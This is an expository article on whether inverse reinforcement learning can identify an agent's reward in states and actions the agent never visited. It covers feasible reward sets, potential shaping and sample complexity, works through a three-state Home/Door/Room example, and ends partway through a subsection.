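# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning for unvisited states and actions

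## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and when a reward counts as identified

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a high total score. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave two reasons for wanting to infer the reward instead. A machine could learn a skill by watching someone who already has it, and a scientist could find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

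Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost behind its actions. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions to infer people's utility functions from their choices. Their work grew into dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust (2026) survey alongside IRL in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both fields face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The problem is worst for situations the agent never encountered and options it never tried, because there is no behaviour to fit.

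### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition model $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A starting distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each initial state, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1.

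A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from a state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function is the same quantity for a state and a first action, after which the agent follows $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

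The advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, is what the agent gains or loses by taking $a$ once and then returning to its policy. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward from the start, $J(\pi)=\sum_s \mu_0(s)V^{\pi}(s)$. Some researchers let the reward depend on the next state as well. As long as the transition model stays fixed, averaging over next states turns such a reward into $r(s,a)$.

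A world with three states, Home, Door and Room, illustrates these quantities. At Home the agent can stay or go to Door. At Door it can go back to Home, or open the door and step into Room. In Room it can choose left or right, and it remains in Room either way. Transitions are deterministic and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying at Home gives a reward of 1 per step, while go, back and open give 0. The demonstrator, the agent an observer watches to infer its reward function, starts at Home and always stays.

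The agent's value at Home is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose it would turn back if it were at Door. Then its value at Door is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the Q-value of going from Home to Door is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the advantage of going is 8.1 − 10 = −1.9. The 1.9 is the discounted reward it would miss on the round trip, 1 now and 0.9 a step later. This description deliberately omits the rewards for left and right. The observer doesn't know any of the rewards and sees only an agent that stays at Home.

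### Why the policy is not enough

Copying a demonstrator in the same environment requires only a policy, not a reward function. Supervised learning can fit that policy to recorded state-action pairs. The reason to infer a reward function is that the environment may change.

Cao and colleagues make that case by pointing to the Lucas critique, an argument about economic forecasting. Economists used to compare possible government policies using models made of equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on, each fitted to past data. They changed the policy variables but held the equations fixed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) objected that the equations summarise people's decision rules, and that people choose those rules based on the environment they expect, so the rules change when the environment does.

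Household spending was Lucas's easiest example. On the theory he used, households spend in proportion to their long-run income, which they have to estimate from past incomes. The best weights to put on past incomes depend on how much of the variation in income is temporary, so a government that changes the pattern of incomes also changes the weights. The old spending equation then fails, even though households want the same things as before. Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but he argued that this had no bearing on whether they could evaluate a new policy.

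In IRL terms, the fitted spending equation is a policy, and the households' wants are the reward. Cao and colleagues conclude that predicting how agents will act in a changed environment may require the specific reward they face, rather than just any reward that reproduces their past actions.

Rawat and Rust describe a case where economists used this reasoning. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that economists can learn almost nothing from past data about what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues fitted a model of car ownership and trading to behaviour under the high tax, recovered consumers' preferences, and computed what the same consumers would do under other tax rates. In the model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut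 carbon dioxide emissions. IRL has also been used on a large scale in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%.

The Danish figures are simulated outcomes, so they can be no more reliable than the preferences used in the simulation, and this is the main weakness of the whole programme. Rawat and Rust also show that two reward functions can imply identical behaviour under the transition model the observer has seen but different behaviour under another. Lucas's argument is a good reason not to carry an old policy into a new environment, but it doesn't establish that anyone can identify the right reward to use there instead.

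### Identification and estimation

An observer may fail to find the reward because there is too little data, which is an estimation problem, or because even unlimited data would not determine the reward, which is an identification problem.

Rawat and Rust define identification by asking whether the map from the reward, discount factor and transition model to a policy can be inverted uniquely. Without further restrictions it cannot, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why. If two reward functions lead to the same policy under the same transition model, they generate every possible trajectory with the same probability, so no algorithm can tell them apart from trajectories alone, however large the sample.

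Cao and colleagues keep the two problems apart by splitting the work into two steps, first from observed actions to the policy and then from the policy to the reward. For the first step, counting is enough:

$$\hat\pi_N(a\mid s)=\frac{\text{number of times the agent took } a \text{ in } s}{\text{number of times the agent was in } s}.$$

As the record grows, this fraction converges to the true probability if the agent enters $s$ infinitely often. A similar count recovers the transition model if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. Cao and colleagues study entropy-regularised agents, which take every available action with positive probability. If such an agent can also get from any state to any other, both conditions hold, so one can treat the policy and transition model as known and ask what remains uncertain about the reward. Both conditions fail for the demonstrator at Home.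 It never enters Door, so its estimated policy there is zero divided by zero, however long the record.

With real data, errors in the estimated policy carry over into the estimated reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses the need to control this effect, because the reward enters only implicitly into the equations that link it to the policy. Identification theorems usually leave these errors out, so they describe a best case that estimates from finite samples fall short of.

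Software usually returns a single reward function anyway, because somebody has added a constraint that picks one from a class of reward functions that all produce the same policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls this constraint a normalisation. The estimated rewards can have reasonable error bars and still depend partly on this convention. Rawat and Rust warn that if the agent's actual reward function does not satisfy the constraint, the model will still fit the observed policy perfectly but may mispredict behaviour in new circumstances.

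Identification therefore comes in degrees. Researchers call a reward identified up to a transformation when unlimited data determine it except for changes of a specified kind. The mildest such change is adding a constant to every reward. In the Home example, adding 5 raises every value by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and changes no decision, so we cannot infer the zero of the reward scale from behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that a constant is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If an agent can end the episode early, adding 5 to the reward for each step gives it a reason to continue. Potential shaping, which changes the reward using a function of the state, is a larger family of undetectable changes.

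What counts as identified also depends on the observer's assumptions. According to the mobility review, choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions about how the world responds, which options were open, what the traveller knew, and how chance entered the decision. For example, if a commuter never takes the train because the station is closed, an analyst who leaves the closure out of the model will conclude that the commuter dislikes trains.

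### When ambiguity does no harm

Many uses of a reward can tolerate ambiguity, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for which ones. It describes a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see, given unlimited data, if that reward were the true one. For a demonstrator, $f(R)$ might be its policy or the probabilities of its trajectories. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same group when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. These groups divide the space of all reward functions, and the data can at best show which group contains the true one.

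The use made of the reward is a function too, say $g$. It takes a reward function and returns what the user wants to know, such as an optimal policy or a forecast. The ambiguity is harmless for that use when

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all } R_1,R_2.$$

This condition means that any two rewards the data cannot distinguish give the user the same answer. Skalse and colleagues write it as $f\preceq g$ and use the same relation to compare data sources.

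One candidate reward gives the agent 1 per step for staying at Home, another gives 2, and both give nothing for anything else. An optimal agent stays at Home under either, so the two rewards belong to the same group. The difference doesn't affect predictions of what the agent does at Home, but it does affect the value of being there, which is 10 under the first reward and 20 under the second. Suppose a new place then opens one unrewarded step away, and the observer knows that being there is worth 1.5 per step to the agent. Moving is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so the agent moves if staying gives 1 and remains if staying gives 2. The observer can't determine from the original observations which the agent will do.

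The same paper shows that if one object can be computed from another, it inherits all of the other's ambiguity and may add more. Trajectories can be computed from the policy once the transition model and starting distribution are given, so watching a demonstrator can never distinguish more rewards than knowing its complete policy. If an agent never leaves Home, its complete policy still includes what it would do at Door, but its trajectories do not.

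Skalse and colleagues find that, within one fixed environment, most of the data sources they examine are good enough for computing an optimal policy. So the existence of many compatible rewards is by itself a poor argument against IRL. But they add that computing an optimal policy for a different environment may require a less ambiguous reward, and under the Lucas critique, the reason to infer a reward is to use it when the environment changes. They also assume that the data come from the kind of agent the algorithm presupposes, and they acknowledge that human demonstrators are rarely perfectly optimal or random in exactly the way a model requires.

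### Four meanings of "unvisited"

The "unvisited" states and actions that give IRL trouble fall into four situations that call for different remedies. Telling these situations apart requires the notion of a policy's support, which *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) defines as the states and state-action pairs that the policy visits with positive probability. The paper works with a fixed number of steps and defines support separately for each step. At Home, the demonstrator's support contains one state, Home, and one state-action pair, staying at Home.

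An unreachable state is one that no policy can reach from the starting states. The example has none as long as the agent starts at Home. If it started in Room, Home and Door would both be unreachable, because left and right never lead out. Rewards in an unreachable state make no difference to the expected total of any policy, so the behaviour of an agent with that starting point gives no evidence about them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a formal version for entropy-regularised agents, in which changes to the reward on zero-probability events are among those that leave the trajectories unchanged. These rewards may matter a great deal if the starting distribution or the transition model changes.

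An unvisited state, in the narrower sense, is a state that some policy could reach but the demonstrator never enters. Door and Room are both of this kind. It is harder than it looks to tell whether the agent's not going there carries information about the rewards it would have received. An agent that takes every action with positive probability has no such unvisited states, since it has some chance of arriving at every reachable state. An optimal agent may leave most reachable states unvisited, which is why Skalse and colleagues prove separate theorems for the two kinds of agent.

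Unvisited states also affect which rewards should count as compatible with the behaviour. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Earlier work required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, so the observer had to know what the demonstrator would do in states it never visited. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the policy achieve the highest expected total reward from the start, so the observer needs to know only what the demonstrator does in the states it visits.

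An untaken action is one that is available in a visited state but that the demonstrator never takes, such as going to Door from Home. The observer has unlimited observations of the state and knows the action was available. Going to Door is also a border action, because it leads from a visited state to an unvisited one. Pairs outside the support of the policy that collected the data never appear, even in an infinite sample, so, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, the data do not determine the transition model there either. Purely theoretical treatments often assume this problem away. The observer in the Home example has a map, but an observer with only recordings of an agent staying at Home would not know where the untaken action leads. Lazzati and colleagues therefore allow a second set of trajectories from a policy that tries more actions. These can supply the missing transitions, but they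 provide no information about the demonstrator's preferences.

Then there are pairs that have positive probability and happen to be missing from a finite sample. Alter the demonstrator so that it goes to Door on one visit to Home in a thousand. A record of 100 visits will contain no such departure with probability 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%, and will look just like the record of an agent that never leaves. More data cure this. If a pair turns up in a trajectory with probability $\rho$, the number of independent trajectories needed to see it at least once with probability $1-\delta$ is

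$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\rho)\big)},$$

which comes to about 3,000 for $\rho=0.001$ and 95% confidence. The bound that Lazzati and colleagues prove for seeing the demonstrator's whole support has the same form, up to logarithmic factors, with the rarest supported pair setting $\rho$. Their demonstrator is deterministic, so one sighting of a state is enough to settle what it does there.

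When an action is missing from the demonstrations, the data alone don't show whether it is rare or has probability zero. The observer has to assume something about the demonstrator to decide, and the choice of assumption changes how much evidence the absence provides.

The original demonstrator never leaves Home. Suppose the observer has a complete map, knows the discount factor, has watched the agent for as long as they like, and is confident that it is optimal. Someone then moves the agent to Room, which is two steps from Home and which the agent could have entered but never did. Will it go left or right? Has the observer learned anything about the reward for going left, the reward for going right, or how the better of the two compares with staying at Home?

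## Why many rewards fit one policy even when every state is observed

Predicting the agent's choice in Room is hard partly because nobody has seen it there. Suppose instead that someone has placed the demonstrator in every state and recorded that it stays at Home, turns back at Door and goes left in Room. The observer also knows the transition model and the discount factor, and knows that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Even with all this information, the reward is still far from determined.

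Early work on the problem already allowed for more than one answer. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) looked for the "criterion function or functions" that lead to a given optimal policy, a year before Kalman's work. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the question into machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000) then worked out exactly which rewards are compatible with a fully known policy.

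### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with rewards that depend only on the state, so a reward function is a vector $R$ with one entry per state. They relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ everywhere. For each action $a$, row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes $a$ in $s$. The demonstrator's values then satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which rearranges to

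$$V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, a standard result in dynamic programming. So $a_1$ is optimal everywhere if, for every other action $a$,

$$R+\gamma P_{a_1}V\;\ge\;R+\gamma P_{a}V$$

in every state. The reward for the present state appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by $\gamma$ and substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

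$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every } a\neq a_1.$$

The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P_{a_1}+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2+\dots$, so its entry for $s$ and $s'$ is the expected number of discounted visits to $s'$ starting from $s$. Multiplying this matrix by $R$ gives the value of each state. Multiplying the result on the left by $P_{a_1}-P_a$ gives the expected value of the next state under the demonstrator's action, minus the expected value under the alternative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the same condition for an arbitrary policy, which removes the need to relabel actions.

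To apply it to the example, suppose for now that rewards depend only on the state, and call them $R_H$, $R_D$ and $R_R$. With a discount factor of 0.9, Home has value $10R_H$, Door has value $R_D+9R_H$ and Room has value $10R_R$. Staying at Home is at least as good as going to Door if $10R_H\ge R_D+9R_H$, or $R_H\ge R_D$. Turning back at Door is at least as good as opening the door if $R_H\ge R_R$. Left and right both lead back to Room, so they add no condition, and no state-only reward can explain why the agent goes left. After watching the agent in every state, the observer knows that Home's reward is at least as high as the other two, but not how Door's compares with Room's.

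Constant rewards always pass the test. If every state gives reward $c$, every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it makes no difference where an action leads. Each row of $P_{a_1}$ and of $P_a$ sums to 1, so multiplying their difference by a constant vector gives zero. Setting $c=0$ gives the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh point out that watching the agent in more environments cannot rule out the zero reward. An algorithm also cannot guarantee to recognise an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, because such an agent may happen to act just like one with a goal.

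### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell's answer was to add a preference among the compatible rewards. They favoured rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and rewards that are small in total. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. It chooses $R$ to maximise

$$\sum_s\min_{a\neq a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;-\;\kappa\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

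subject to the optimality condition and a bound $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. Here $P_a(s)$ is row $s$ of $P_a$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the size penalty. Without the bound, the program could often increase the margin indefinitely by multiplying all the rewards by a larger and larger number.

For the example, the objective is $(R_H-R_D)+10(R_H-R_R)$ minus the penalty. With $R_{\max}=1$, the solution depends on $\kappa$ as follows.

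| Penalty weight $\kappa$ | Home | Door | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| between 1 and 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| between 10 and 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row fits the recorded policy, so the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one setting of $\kappa$ to another. But if Home closed and the agent had to settle permanently at either Door or Room, a researcher who had set $\kappa$ to 5 would predict Door, and one who had set it to 0.5 or 10.5 would predict indifference.

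Ng and Russell tested their methods on problems where they knew the true reward. In a five-by-five grid, where an agent moves to a rewarded corner with occasional slips, they recovered a reward close to the true one, with its peak at the goal. They also tested mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They built the reward from bump-shaped functions of the car's position and recovered the main feature of the true reward, that reaching the hilltop is better than being anywhere else. Because the car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, nobody can write down every constraint. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the remedy of sampling some of the constraints and penalising violations instead of forbidding them, in case no reward built from the chosen functions makes the policy optimal.

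These results were encouraging, but the grid had only one rewarded square, and a size penalty favours rewards of that kind. Amin and Singh set a harder test, using ten-by-ten mazes in which one square gave a reward of 10, five squares gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The aim was to recover both the locations of the rewarding squares and their relative values. They ran the linear program on 100 random mazes with a range of penalty weights, each time giving it the agent's complete policy in one maze. Even for the best combination of maze and penalty weight, the error in the worst-estimated square was more than 5, over half the largest reward. Researchers have since proposed many other selection rules, including maximum entropy.

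### Potential shaping

When rewards can depend on actions and next states as well, some changes to them are undetectable in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, came to these changes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where programmers hand out extra rewards to help an agent learn faster and want to be sure that they don't change what the agent ends up doing. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

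$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ the discounted total of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the path starts. For every policy, then, the new value of a state is $V^\pi(s)-\Phi(s)$ and the new Q-value is $Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. All the actions in a state move up or down by the same amount, so their ranking and their advantages stay as they were.

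The original rewards in the example are 1 for staying at Home and 0 for go, back and open. If $\Phi(\text{Door})=5$ and the potential is zero elsewhere, the reward for go rises by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the rewards for back and open each fall by 5. The value of Door falls from 9 to 4, but the Q-value of going there from Home is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.1. The agent gains 4.5 on its way to Door and loses 5 when it leaves one step later, and discounting reduces that loss to 4.5, so the two cancel.

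The penalty for leaving is needed to keep the optimal policy unchanged. If the agent received an extra 4.5 for going to Door and no penalty for leaving, it would do best to move back and forth between Home and Door forever, for a total reward of about 23.7 instead of 10. Ng, Harada and Russell traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that no potential function could produce.

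Adding a constant to every reward is also a case of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to each reward.

### What shaping leaves out

Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change any decision either, since it only changes the units. But shaping and scaling together don't account for all the rewards that fit one policy in one environment. Others fit because a policy is optimal as long as the value of each action it takes is at least as high as the value of every alternative, and many different rewards can satisfy these inequalities.

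The advantage of going to Door was −1.9. Holding the other rewards and the agent's choice at Door fixed, the observer can raise the reward for going from 0 to as much as 1.9, or lower it without limit, and staying at Home remains optimal. The agent therefore stays whether the reward for going is 0 or −1,000. Shaping and scaling cannot turn one of these rewards into the other, because changing the reward for going changes only one advantage, while shaping changes none and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

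This is consistent with another result in the same paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, that shaping and positive scaling are the only transformations guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. In a different environment, where going led somewhere worth 100, an agent with a reward of 0 for going would leave Home, and an agent with a reward of −1,000 would not. When the environment is fixed and known, more transformations preserve the optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues characterise the full set for a given task.

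### Describing the whole feasible set

Since 2021 a line of research has put off the choice of a single reward and tried to describe all the compatible ones. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, show that a reward belongs to the feasible set exactly when someone can write it as

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

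where $V$ is any function of the state, and $\zeta$ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for actions it doesn't take. The formula is the definition of the Q-function rearranged: $V$ is the demonstrator's value function and $-\zeta$ is the advantage. The terms in $V$ amount to potential shaping applied to the zero reward, and $\zeta$ is the slack.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a deterministic demonstrator, each reward function that fits the policy corresponds to a choice of $S$ values for $V$ and $S(A-1)$ slacks for $\zeta$. That makes $SA$ free numbers, which is also the number of entries in a reward function, so the policy fixes none of the entries and only requires the slacks to be nonnegative.

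With this freedom, Room in the example can be worth 1,000 while Home stays at 10 and Door at 9, if going left in Room gives 100 per step. Turning back at Door is still optimal as long as the reward for opening the door is −891 or lower. The state-only version of the problem ruled this out because it required $R_H\ge R_R$. An observer who sees the agent turn back and concludes that it doesn't much like Room is assuming that opening the door carries only a small penalty.

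### How many samples the feasible set takes

In practice the learner has to estimate the transition model and the policy. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues let it query any state-action pair, and each query returns a next state and the demonstrator's action in the state queried. A deterministic demonstrator reveals its action in a state at the first query, so most of the effort goes into the transition model. Suppose the learner will use the reward in a target environment with discount factor $\gamma'$, and wants the optimal Q-values there to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices for each state-action pair is of order

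$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma')^2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted error quadruples this number. Raising both discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000, because errors in the model then build up over many more future steps. The paper's TRAVEL algorithm reduces the number by sampling actions less often when they are clearly inferior under the reward it has selected.

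The guarantee requires every reward that is feasible in the original environment to be feasible in the target too, which is a strong condition. Suppose the target differs only in that going from Home leads straight into Room. If Room is worth 1,000, the agent goes, and if Room is worth nothing, it stays. Both rewards fit the behavior recorded in the original environment, so the condition fails. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues consider some condition of this kind unavoidable, because seeing an agent take the best action doesn't show how much worse the others are.

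That analysis compares the estimated set with the true one at selected rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for accuracy across the whole set. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every reward in each set has a close neighbour in the other. For tasks that last $H$ steps, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm that achieves error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs a number of samples of order at least

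$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big).$$

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$. Sampling all state-action pairs equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no other sampling scheme can do much better in the worst case. The bound holds even when the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy, so it counts only the samples needed to learn the transition model. One hard case in the proof has a state where all actions but one lead to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and the remaining action makes one outcome slightly more likely. The learner has to find that action to know which rewards would lead the demonstrator not to choose it.

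The state-only assumption ruled out many rewards in the example, but Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli show that it can also make the set of feasible rewards very sensitive to errors in the transition model. In their example, the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to state $s_+$ with probability slightly above one half, and otherwise to $s_-$. The alternative action gives exactly even odds. With state-only rewards, the choice implies that $s_+$ is at least as rewarding as $s_-$. If a tiny estimation error puts the probability slightly below one half, the same choice implies the reverse. A reward of 1 for $s_+$ and −1 for $s_-$ is feasible under the true model, but it differs by at least 1 in some entry from every reward in the estimated set, however small the estimation error. When rewards may depend on actions, a slightly higher reward for the chosen action can offset the error, so the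 true and estimated sets remain close. Metelli and colleagues caution that this is a problem with estimating the set through the transition model, and doesn't prove that state-only rewards are unlearnable.

Finding the rewards that fit a policy becomes harder as the number of states grows. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) report in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no algorithm available at the time could handle problems with large state spaces. The query model also makes the strong assumption that the learner can ask what the demonstrator would do in states the demonstrator would never enter by itself. An observer who has only the demonstrator's own trajectories must use the weaker definition of feasibility from Lazzati and colleagues, which even more rewards satisfy.

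## What an optimal agent's behaviour says about states it never enters

Suppose the observer in the example sees only the demonstrator's own trajectories, in which the demonstrator stays at Home forever. The observer still has the map and the discount factor, and still knows that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. But the trajectories contain no choices made at Door or in Room, so the observer learns only that the demonstrator could have gone to those places and didn't.

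### Leaving must not pay

Skalse and colleagues work out how much this reveals. For each state, choose a non-empty set of actions $\mathcal{O}(s)$. In the states the demonstrator visits, this has to be the set of actions that are optimal for it. Everywhere else the choice is free. A reward $r'$ fits the trajectories exactly when, for some such choice, there is a function $\Psi$ of the state with

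$$r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Psi(s')\;\le\;\Psi(s)\qquad\text{for all } s,a,$$

and the two sides are equal only for the actions in $\mathcal{O}(s)$.

The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one action that makes the two sides equal. $\Psi(s)$ is therefore the maximum of the left side over actions, which is the Bellman optimality equation. Its only solution is the optimal value function under $r'$, so $\Psi$ is that function, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones. In visited states, these are the recorded actions. Conversely, any reward that makes the recorded actions optimal in the visited states meets the condition, with its own optimal value function as $\Psi$.

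The observer can assume that any non-empty set of actions is optimal in each unvisited state. Door and Room each have two actions, so each has three such sets. That makes nine combinations, whereas knowing the whole policy would leave only one.

Skalse and colleagues say the reward in unvisited states can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily". If the reward in an unvisited state were high enough, an optimal demonstrator would have gone there, unless the reward for leaving the visited states were low enough to compensate. Only the rewards in unreachable states are arbitrary.

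The theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action it never takes in a visited state is strictly worse than those it does take. Without this assumption, an untaken action could be equally good, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any record of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues think the assumption may be demanding, but that making it wrongly does little harm in training. The learner may rule out some optimal actions, but it won't mistake a bad action for an optimal one.

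### The ceilings in the example

To put numbers on this, suppose the observer learns from some other source that staying pays 1 per step and that going, turning back and opening the door pay nothing. Only the rewards for left and right remain unknown. Staying is worth 10 in total, so going to Door can't be worth more:

$$0+0.9\,V(\text{Door})\le 10,\qquad\text{so}\quad V(\text{Door})\le 11.11.$$

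Opening the door is one of the things the agent could do at Door, so

$$0+0.9\,V(\text{Room})\le V(\text{Door})\le 11.11,\qquad\text{so}\quad V(\text{Room})\le 12.35.$$

The agent can't leave Room, so a total of 12.35 means the larger of the rewards for left and right is at most 1.235 per step. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action, these totals must be strictly below the ceilings. Here are four candidate rewards for Room.

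| Left | Right | Value of going from Home | Fits the record? | Choice if placed in Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 9.72 | yes | left |
| 0 | 1.2 | 9.72 | yes | right |
| −1,000 | −1,001 | 8.1 | yes | left |
| 1.3 | 0 | 10.53 | no | left |

Swapping the rewards for left and right wouldn't change what the agent did at Home, so the observer can't predict which way an agent moved to Room will go. The observer also can't put a limit on how bad Room is. If Room is terrible, the agent turns back at Door, and making Room even worse doesn't change the value of going to Door.

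In the first two rows, Room gives a reward of 1.2 per step and Home gives only 1. The agent stays at Home because reaching Room takes two steps with no reward, and at this discount factor the delay outweighs the higher reward. If the same agent were placed at Door, it would open the door. Its staying at Home therefore also doesn't show that it prefers Home to Room.

The same reasoning works in any environment where the observer can trust that the demonstrator is optimal and knew its options. The demonstrator's behaviour sets an upper bound on the total value of what it passed up, but no lower bound, and it doesn't rank the options inside the places it never entered. The upper bound is lower when those places are closer and the agent is more patient. A room 20 unrewarded steps from Home could give a reward of 8.2 per step without making it worth leaving Home. With a discount factor of 0.99,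 staying is worth 100 and the bound for the original Room drops to 1.02 per step, since a patient agent would make the trip for a small improvement.

When transitions are random, the ceiling applies only to the average value of the possible next states. Suppose going from Home led to Door or a cliff with equal probability, and neither could be reached any other way. We could then infer from the record only that their average value is at most 11.11. Door could be worth 1,000 if the cliff were worth about −978 or less.

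### A ceiling that moves

These figures depend on the outside information that going to Door costs nothing. The demonstrator never took that action, so its record can't supply the reward for it. Suppose instead that going costs 100, perhaps because the path is painful. Then Door can be worth up to 110/0.9 = 122.2 and Room up to 135.8, which is 13.58 per step. The record by itself supports only a constraint on the whole trip:

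$$r(\text{go})+0.9\,r(\text{open})+0.81\,V(\text{Room})\le 10.$$

Seeing the agent stay at Home gives the observer one inequality for three unknown numbers, even when the observer knows the value of staying. The agent might want to be in Room but dislike the journey too much to go, or it might not mind the journey but see no value in being in Room.

Potential shaping alone can move the ceiling on the values of unvisited states by any amount. If Door and Room have a potential of −1,000 and Home has a potential of zero, the values of Door and Room rise by 1,000 and the reward for going falls by 900. After discounting, the two changes cancel for an agent deciding at Home. To say anything definite about how good Room is, the observer has to fix the reward of the border action by some other means, usually an assumption.

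### Rewards that certainly fit and rewards that might

So far, the observer has known the transition model. Lazzati and colleagues ask what happens when the observer must also estimate it from recorded trajectories. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, but the same reasoning applies to the discounted example.

Their looser definition of the feasible set amounts to requiring the demonstrator's actions to be optimal only in the states it visits. The new set contains the old one, which required optimality everywhere. It is the union of the old feasible sets for all complete policies that agree with the demonstrator in the visited states. In the example, four deterministic policies agree in this way, one for each pairing of back or open with left or right.

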